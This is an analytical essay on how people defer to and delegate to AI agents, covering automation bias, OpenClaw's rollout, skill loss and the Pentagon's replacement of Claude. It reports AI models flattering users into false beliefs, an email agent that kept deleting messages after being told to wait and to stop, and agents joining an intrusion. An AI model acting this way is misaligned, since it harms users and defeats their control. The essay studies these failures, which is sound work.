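The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, usually because Claude had agreed too readily with what the user already thought. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some users sent a message Claude had written and immediately regretted it. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 percent) than in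 those about software (under 1 percent).

Even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and could count only what users mentioned in it. The classifiers also made mistakes, and users of other chatbots may behave differently. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, such problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who gave ratings may also have changed.

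Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment higher than average. They usually asked for the verdicts and scripts, and seldom objected to them. A company that trained its models only to please users in the short term could therefore unintentionally encourage deference. In a test, Anthropic's training signal, which rewards more than user approval, did little to encourage or discourage such answers.

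### When the law treats advice as a decision

European law restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation might try to avoid the restriction by having a person sign each decision. The European Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency.

A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and gave her only a general outline. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank decided whether to lend. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision and the bank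 would not know how the score worked. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the law's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent, and must generally offer safeguards such as a way to contest the result.

The court recognised that a system can decide an outcome without any right to do so, but it did not define "strongly". The case was an easy one, since the German court that referred it had said that banks almost always refused a consumer loan to an applicant with a poor score. Even that doesn't prove that the banks deferred to the score, because a bank that carefully checked each applicant might refuse most of the same people. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) also criticises data-protection law, in which it includes this case, for giving rights to individuals and overlooking how AI systems reorganise decisions on a large scale. The rule would not cover the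 purchasing agent at all, because the agent orders gloves and doesn't judge people.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Human review protected few people in the Netherlands. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. An official who knows only that an application has a high score can't judge whether the score is right, and can only search the application for something wrong.

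The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far too much money back from them. Many fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The model was partly to blame because it unfairly brought some families under suspicion, but most of the fault lay with people. Politicians had demanded a hard line on fraud. The authority made parents repay a whole year's benefit if they could not prove they had paid their own small share of the costs, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. Investigators also stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used one childcare agency, without evidence against each family. With a fairer model, different families would have gone through the same ordeal. Even with the existing model, officials could have prevented much of the harm if they had known the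 reasons for a score and been free to forgive small mistakes.

### Planting errors to measure deference

The share of recommendations that staff accept is a poor measure of both deference and approval fatigue. Suppose 200 of an AI agent's 10,000 recommendations are wrong. One manager rejects exactly those 200. Another rejects 200 at random, about 4 of which are wrong. Both managers accept 98 percent of recommendations, but the first accepts no wrong ones and the second accepts about 196.

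The hospital can tell them apart by planting errors, as it would to measure its reviewers' catch rate. If the staff accept 35 of 50 wrong orders, their measured deference is 70 percent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used the same approach with trainee doctors, counting the answers that matched a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. With 50 planted orders, the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 81 percent, so small changes from month to month are weak evidence that deference has changed.

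Several refinements make the result more useful:

1. Plant only errors that a reviewer could detect from the information available. Accepting an undetectable error is not a failure of judgement.
2. Give comparable staff the same 50 cases without a recommendation. If they make the same mistake in 10 of them, the advice accounts for only 25 of the 35 errors.
3. Count how many correct recommendations the staff reject. Someone who rejects everything has a deference score of zero and is no use to the hospital.
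4. In some cases, remove the best supplier from the list of options and see whether anyone asks about it. Otherwise the test misses the influence the agent gains by choosing what to show.

Staff with a deference of 70 percent catch 30 percent of errors, so the hospital's review threshold would be about 1.7 percent.

### Which remedies have worked

Combining feedback with pay has one of the largest measured effects on how far people defer to AI advice. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0 percent for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without immediate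 feedback, and the effect was much smaller. In one experiment, the share of correct answers among people with access to AI rose from 11 to 16 percent. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment probably came from the feedback. Few jobs naturally provide immediate feedback, but a hospital can create it by planting errors and telling reviewers straight away which ones they missed.

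A second opinion from other models also helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in the recommendations for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The traffic light can only help with errors that the other models notice, and doctors may defer to it too.

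Asking people to judge before they see the advice directly targets anchoring. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this, along with making people wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, the three measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. People who judge first can still be swayed by wrong advice. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinically important threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. The paper reports a 7 percent rate of automation bias, but that counts assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher.

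Some older evidence supports requiring people to give reasons. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But a written justification is weaker evidence of thought now that a reviewer can ask a chatbot to write it. Explanations from the AI itself are less promising, because they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Designers can also have the AI withhold advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm overall but made clinicians miss more cases.

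The simplest improvement may be to make it easy to disagree with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. If Ruiz can approve an order with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the hospital is giving her an incentive to agree, because agreeing saves her time.

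She has time to judge first in the unusual cases that the agent must refer to her under its mandate. In those cases, the agent should show her the stock records and all the eligible suppliers, and reveal its own choice only after she has entered hers. Judging first on routine orders would mean repeating the agent's work, so for the staff who check those orders, it is better to plant errors and tell them immediately whether they caught them.

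## What the least careful users allow

A hospital may supervise its own purchasing agent well, but its suppliers and patients will have agents too, and some of these users will set almost no limits on theirs. The AI Futures Project objects that the most aggressive users set the pace, however careful the others are. Figures for the typical user don't refute this objection, because it is about users like these.

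### Why average caution misleads

Suppose each of n users independently removes all limits from their agent with probability q. The chance that all of them keep some limits is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does not is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.5 percent and 1,000 users, the chance that at least one user is careless is about 99.3 percent, even though 995 of them are careful on average. Halving q would lower that chance only to 92 percent, and lowering it to 5 percent would require a q of about 1 in 19,500. A campaign for more caution would therefore reduce the number of careless users but hardly change the chance that there is at least one.

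The formula assumes that users decide independently. If most of them keep the software's default settings, a safe default could make nearly all of them careful, and an unsafe one could make nearly all of them careless at once.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem with the same arithmetic. Several parties can each take an action that affects everybody, and all want what is best for everybody. Each estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic party decides for all. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each party has a 16 percent chance of wrongly going ahead. With four parties, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to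 Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it in 1859.

The analogy with AI agents holds where one careless act can cause the whole harm. It is weaker for most everyday use, because a careless user typically endangers one inbox, while Austin's rabbits overran a continent. The motives differ too. In the model, people go ahead because they have misjudged the common good, so sharing information or voting would help. A user who removes limits to save time may be right that it does, and may not care who else it affects.

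Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in such situations act alone less often, for instance by deferring to a law or a majority. They concede that the historical evidence for this advice is mixed, since many dissidents who ignored it did a lot of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that concession. The point is somewhat persuasive here, because hobbyists who tried agents early found many of the flaws that more careful organisations could then avoid.

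### OpenClaw's first months

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. By May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). It needs the user's files, account logins and third-party plugins to be useful. It can also install new skills or rewrite its own code. Some people let it trade shares.

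*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts and comments in which people described using OpenClaw. Users who valued the agent's ability to act on its own tended to give it more access over time, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Only about a tenth of the posts were mainly about what the agent could access and who controlled that access. Users who restricted its access usually did so when they installed it, for example by running it on a rented server, away from their files. A language model classified the posts, and people who write about an agent on Reddit are probably more enthusiastic about it than most users.

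*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, cites reports from late March of more than 500,000 installations that anyone could reach over the internet. Attackers could have taken control of over 15,000 of these through known flaws. That is about 3 percent, or six times the q in the example, though it leaves out installations that were not exposed. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to mistakes in configuration, cloud hosting and users' choices. One user in Ma and colleagues' sample blamed the default settings. If that is right, the developers were partly responsible for the carelessness.

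Other reports describe actual damage, including an agent that sent hundreds of unwanted messages after its user connected it to iMessage. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI*, investigators also reportedly found a badly configured database that exposed about 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords.

### Summer Yue's inbox

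The safety researcher in Yan's example, whose agent began deleting her email, was Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. For weeks she had tried the agent, OpenClaw, on a small test inbox, where it suggested what to delete and waited for her approval. In February 2026 she let it into her real inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to". That inbox was so big that the software had to condense the conversation to make room, which is called compaction. Yue said her instruction got lost during compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

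The agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that Yue repeatedly told it to stop, but she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Compaction may not fully explain the agent's behavior. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in its files, but thought she might have missed one.

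Yue called it a rookie mistake, but she had tested the agent, given it a clear instruction and looked for conflicting ones. She lacked a limit outside the conversation. An account that could read and label messages but not delete them would have protected her even after compaction. The agent afterwards wrote that it would keep her rule in its memory, but that would only have been another written instruction and would not have restricted its access.

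So q includes careful people whose limits fail, as well as people who set no limits. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, made a similar point at a technology conference in Barcelona, saying that if Meta's head of AI safety has such problems, everyone should ask how to delegate to agents in a trusted way (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

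### How norms differ

Many companies reacted within weeks. Financial News' *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026) reported in February that the South Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had restricted OpenClaw internally. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* reported that a Meta executive told his team to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. On 12 February the Dutch data protection authority formally warned against OpenClaw and similar agents.

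China's response was divided. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that in March, state-owned enterprises and government agencies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some notices banned it even on personal phones that used the office network, while others only required prior approval. Meanwhile, cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering multimillion-yuan subsidies to start-ups that built on it. The difference between a state bank and a start-up within China was therefore at least as large as any difference between countries.

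These rules show what employers feared, but employees may have ignored them, so usage data are better evidence of what people do. In its study of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent acted and for how much harm a mistake could do.

| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
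| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The first four rows are consistent with people allowing agents less autonomy where mistakes are serious, and they suggest that norms are stricter in medicine than among cryptocurrency traders. But each row describes a task, and a single hospital might allow much more autonomy in billing than with patients' records. Although many examples in the fifth row were probably security tests, that row combines the most risk with the most autonomy. About 80 percent of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, which leaves about a fifth with none visible. Programmers also become less strict with experience, as the rise in automatic approval among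 Claude Code's users showed.

It is harder to tell whether careful organisations have to follow careless ones. Kakao restricted OpenClaw for its own staff but made its developer platform compatible with it, according to Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open source AI OpenClaw*. Competition seems to have affected what Kakao offered its customers more than what it allowed on its own computers. China's banks received their warnings during a craze for OpenClaw, so caution was still possible, at least for government-supervised institutions.

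### What downloadable models change

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse certain requests, watch for misuse and close a customer's account, so it is one of the parties whose cooperation the agent needs. When OpenClaw uses a hosted model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that company keeps some control over even the most careless user. But some users in Ma and colleagues' sample ran Qwen or Gemma, models that anyone can download. Once a model is on the user's computer, its developer cannot see what it does or switch it off. Users with some skill can also retrain it to refuse fewer requests.

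Limits set by other people still apply, such as a bank's payment cap or a supplier's right to refuse an order. Downloadable models therefore move the work of setting limits from a few AI companies to the many organisations that agents deal with, some of which won't do it well.

Releasing such a model is also a much better example of the unilateralist's curse than using one carelessly, because one release gives everyone access and nobody can recall the copies. If five developers each independently had the 16 percent chance of misjudging a harmful release, the chance that at least one would release the model would be 58 percent.

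### Nobody can delegate more than they hold

The best reply to this is that careless people have little power to give away. Someone who removes every limit hands over only their own files, accounts and money. Yue's agent, for example, could delete only Yue's email. If 1,000 users hold equal amounts of power and 0.5 percent of them hand over everything, AI agents end up with 0.5 percent of the total. The 99.3 percent chance that at least one user is careless matters only where one careless person is enough to cause harm. The average is the right figure where harm depends on the total power people hand over.

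This argument answers the fear that one reckless hobbyist could give an AI system control of a country, but it is weaker where many small grants come under the same control. Suppose each of the 15,000 exploitable OpenClaw installations had access to $2,000. An attacker who took over all of them would control $30 million, although no user had granted more than $2,000. The agents might also act together without an attacker, as OpenAI's did when hundreds of them joined the break-in at Hugging Face.

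The reply also assumes that power is spread evenly. Imagine 999 hospitals that each spend 2 million dollars a month on supplies, and a national purchasing body that spends 2 billion. If each of these 1,000 buyers has a 0.5 percent chance of removing all limits on its agents, agents will on average have unlimited control of 0.5 percent of the spending. But there is a 1 in 200 chance that the national body removes its limits, which would give agents control of more than half. Software suppliers can have a similarly large effect. Tencent and Alibaba offered their own versions of OpenClaw with one-click installation, so one company's default settings could determine how much thousands of customers delegated.

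Employees also complicate the reply, because they can use systems they don't own. A finance clerk who installs an agent on an office laptop may give it access to the hospital's payment system without the hospital's agreement. This is presumably why so many of the bans covered work computers.

The reply fails most clearly when an agent harms people other than its user. The user whose agent flooded iMessage had every right to use the account, but other people received the messages. An inbox holds other people's secrets, and an attacker can use one insecure computer to reach others. Limiting what users can hand over therefore doesn't limit the harm an agent can do with it. Liability would probably do more than advice to make careless users careful.

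### Dealing with other people's agents

The hospital should expect to deal with an agent that has no limits. If each of its 40 suppliers has a 5 percent chance of using one, the chance that at least one supplier does is 87 percent.

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, collected 543 suggestions from Reddit users for making OpenClaw safer and grouped them into seven strategies, including isolation, human approval and access to no more than the task needs. The hospital can require all seven of its own staff, but it can only ask its suppliers to adopt them. For their agents, it needs checks that work at its own door:

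1. **Identity.** Accept messages only from agents that a supplier has registered in advance, each with its own credential. Because thieves can steal credentials, as the exposed tokens show, this alone is not enough.
2. **Mandate.** Ask for a statement, signed by a named person at the supplier, of what the agent may agree to, up to what amount and until what date. AP2's signed mandates already do this for payments.
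3. **Confirmation.** Before acting on new bank details or a long commitment, have Ana Ruiz, the head of purchasing, phone the supplier on a number the hospital already has.
4. **Containment.** Treat whatever the agent writes as information and never as an instruction, limit how many messages it can send in an hour, and give it no login to the hospital's systems.
5. **Liability.** Write into the supply contract that the supplier answers for whatever its agent agrees to or damages.

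A valid mandate proves that the supplier authorized the agent, but the supplier may have done so carelessly. A supplier that has removed every limit on its agent can truthfully certify that the agent may agree to anything, including selling gloves at a tenth of their cost. The hospital would be unwise to accept such an offer, because a supplier that discovers the mistake may dispute the contract and deliver nothing. The hospital's purchasing agent should therefore refer unusually low prices to Ruiz as well as unusually high ones, though the mandate she gave it does not yet require this.

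## Whether authority can be taken back

The hospital may want to stop using the purchasing agent even if it wrote the mandate well, perhaps because the agent has become unreliable or the vendor has changed its terms. To stop, it needs the legal right to end the arrangement, a technical way to shut the system down, and the ability to do the work without it. A hospital that has the first two may still leave the agent running if it has no other way to order supplies, such as gloves, that its wards need the next day.

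### Why the practical ability fades

The hospital can check fairly easily whether it has the right to suspend its purchasing agent and a switch that stops it. The mandate lets Ana Ruiz, the head of purchasing, suspend the agent at any time, although the hospital may have to keep paying the vendor until a notice period ends. Closing the purchasing account stops the orders. Switches do fail, as Summer Yue found when she could not stop her email agent from her phone, but Ruiz can test hers in an afternoon. It is harder to check whether staff can still order supplies by hand, because nobody notices them losing that ability while the agent works.

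Part of the loss is skill, since people get worse at tasks they no longer do. Staff also leave, and the hospital has little reason to replace them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are likely to take over the routine tasks that junior staff learn from, so the hospital could run out of experienced buyers without dismissing anyone. They suggest giving juniors tasks slightly beyond their current skill.

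The work also changes. Suppose the hospital used to place 3,000 large orders a month. The agent made ordering so easy that it now places 10,000 small ones, and the hospital has turned half of its storeroom into a treatment room. Going back to ordering by hand would mean placing more than three times as many orders as before, or finding more storage space. If the stock forecasts and order history also exist only in one vendor's software, even moving to another AI agent would be slow.

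Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that a right to refuse automation means little if exercising that right brings delay or worse service. This standard is demanding, because nearly every withdrawal brings some delay, but it explains why a suspension clause alone is weak evidence of how much control the hospital has kept.

### What a reserve of clerks would cost

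Suppose the hospital keeps four clerks who can each spend 150 hours a month on ordering, and a manual order takes 20 minutes. Together they can place 1,800 orders a month, or 18 percent of the usual 10,000. Placing every order by hand would take 23 clerks.

At 30 dollars an hour, each clerk costs 4,500 dollars a month. Suppose also that each unplaced order costs the hospital an average of 50 dollars, because a ward has to borrow stock or pay for express delivery. After a withdrawal, the hospital hires and trains new clerks every month until it can place all the orders again.

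| Clerks in reserve | Monthly cost of the reserve | Share of orders they can place | New clerks each month | Orders missed before full recovery | Cost of missed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18,000 dollars | 18% | 5 | 19,300 | 965,000 dollars |
| 4 | 18,000 dollars | 18% | 2 | 41,500 | 2,075,000 dollars |
| 12 | 54,000 dollars | 54% | 5 | 7,050 | 352,500 dollars |
| 23 | 103,500 dollars | 100% | None | 0 | 0 |

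Keeping 12 clerks instead of four costs an extra 36,000 dollars a month and saves 612,500 dollars if the hospital withdraws. Ignoring the wages of new staff, the larger reserve pays for itself only if the hospital expects to withdraw more often than once every 17 months. Few hospitals would expect that, so a sensible finance director would keep the reserve small. This supports the main objection, because the hospital becomes dependent on the agent through a series of reasonable decisions.

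Orders vary widely around the 50-dollar average, though. If critical items account for 1,500 orders a month, four clerks can place all of them and still have time for 300 others. The hospital could also buy several months' office supplies at once. A reserve of 18 percent may therefore be enough to keep patients safe, provided the hospital has decided in advance which orders matter most and the clerks still know how to do the work.

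### The ironies of automation

People who hand a task to a machine might not be able to take it back, because they can lose the skill to do it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave those same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching gives them no practice at the task, and they have to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than the routine work did. The first people to supervise a machine can rely on what they learned by doing the job themselves, but their successors have never done it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

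Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that the problem can get worse if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of good work and train their models on them, because approvals from tired users will teach the models to write plans that are easy to skim. This is a position paper, so it relies on other people's measurements.

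They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a person evaluates a search result but has to authorize an agent's actions, which means following a plan while it is under way. That difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder, not that it's impossible. Their recommendation that people regularly do the task without AI seems wise either way. The clerks who review the agent's orders are probably the ones the hospital is counting on to replace it.

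### Skill loss in experiments

Most experiments test learners, who may never acquire a skill if AI does the work for them. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, describes a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students. A GPT-4 tutor raised marks in maths practice by 48 percent, but students who had used it did 17 percent worse in an exam without it than students who had never had it. In another trial, 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored about 50 percent in a later quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others.

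People may also give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which participants solved more problems while they had AI, but solved fewer and skipped more than the control group after losing it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people did worse on logic puzzles without AI than their scores with it suggested. A hospital that judged its clerks by their work with the agent could likewise overestimate how well they would do without it.

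*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results do not establish durable skill loss. The harm also depends on the tool's design, since a maths tutor that guided students largely avoided it. None of these experiments shows what happens to experts who already have the skill, and withdrawing authority from an AI depends on those experts.

### The colonoscopy studies

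The best-known evidence on experts comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was switched on. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

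| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unassisted detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. After the AI arrived, their detection rate was about 3 points higher with it than without it. Even with its help, however, they found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, warns that a system can seem to add more and more value because the people it is compared with are getting worse.

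The fall has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which strongly affects what they find. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they were highest at first, as would happen if those high rates were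 partly luck.

In reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed it to generate hypotheses. At the time of its search, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

A Norwegian trial then tested what happens when the AI is removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres went from 28.3 percent before the AI period to 27.2 percent after it for the six experienced doctors, and from 31.9 to 36.3 percent for the seven inexperienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant. Six of the 13 doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed the same,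 which is about what chance would produce.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. That is plausible but unproven. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegians is wide enough to include a fall of roughly 5 points, almost as large as the Polish one. The AI also had not improved their results, so they may never have relied on it much.

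A temporary loss could still matter a great deal to a hospital. If the purchasing agent fails on a Tuesday, the hospital depends on how well its clerks work on Wednesday. The Polish study is closer to that situation, while the Norwegian trial is more informative about how people do after a planned and lasting withdrawal.

### When delegating feeds on itself

Skill also affects how much people delegate. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this with a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks p that they delegate. Skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and Δ measures the strength of the decay. If p never changes, skill settles at

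(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

When Δ is 2, someone who always delegates 20 percent of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67 and someone who always delegates half ends up with 0.33, so both keep some skill indefinitely.

The result changes if people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do. They then drift towards one of two extremes, doing everything themselves with full skill or delegating everything with none. For a person who is exactly as skilled as the AI, the tipping point is

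p = (1 − a) / (1 − (1 − Δ)a)

where a is the AI's skill. If Δ is 2 and the AI's skill is 0.5, that person slides into full dependence by delegating more than 33 percent of tasks. If both have a skill of 0.8, 11 percent is enough. A better AI therefore makes dependence more likely at any given level of human skill.

Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to real data, so the percentages are only illustrations. Their conclusion that delegating leads to worse work in the long run than never using AI depends on the assumption that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect and overtakes the AI. If the AI stays ahead of everyone, the work suffers from the lost skill only when someone takes the AI away.

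The fixed-share case suggests a remedy. If the hospital always gives its clerks the same share of orders, a good month for the agent no longer reduces the clerks' practice. The hospital has to keep to that share even when it seems, from the figures, to be wasting money.

### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The American military made a much larger withdrawal in 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the freedom to use them for any lawful purpose. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

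The Pentagon planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August, according to a BBC report relayed by the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. In June it was testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 31 August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the military's internal AI portal, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

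On 10 September Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that he called it a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made the model. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. 정 attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the delay was more than a month.

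The move had drawbacks. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, while allied intelligence agencies were warning that advanced AI could soon speed up cyberattacks. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed the military's portal, which did not let users build agents or connect AI to their inboxes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the models themselves. Michael said that military users preferred the replacements, but he had an obvious interest in saying so.

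A California judge who ruled against the Pentagon still left it free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Judge Rita Lin's ruling on 27 August struck down Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, an order for federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and restrictions on military contractors. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

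A very large organisation therefore replaced a model embedded in classified systems within about eight months. It gave the work to other AI models, so the case provides almost no evidence about whether human analysts could have taken the work back.

### Italy's ban and two companies that changed course

Italy came closer to testing what happens when people lose access to an AI tool. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority announced an order that led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of the programmers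 probably recovered by using ChatGPT anyway.

Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used data on over 36,000 programmers and found a more mixed effect. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, and other coding assistants remained available. Programmers whose agents now write most of their code would probably find a ban much harder.

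Some companies have brought people back by choice. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again while keeping the assistant. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff union disputed the bank's claim that fewer customers were calling, and the bank reversed the cuts in August. The reversal must have been much easier because staff had so little time to leave.

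### Costly, or impossible?

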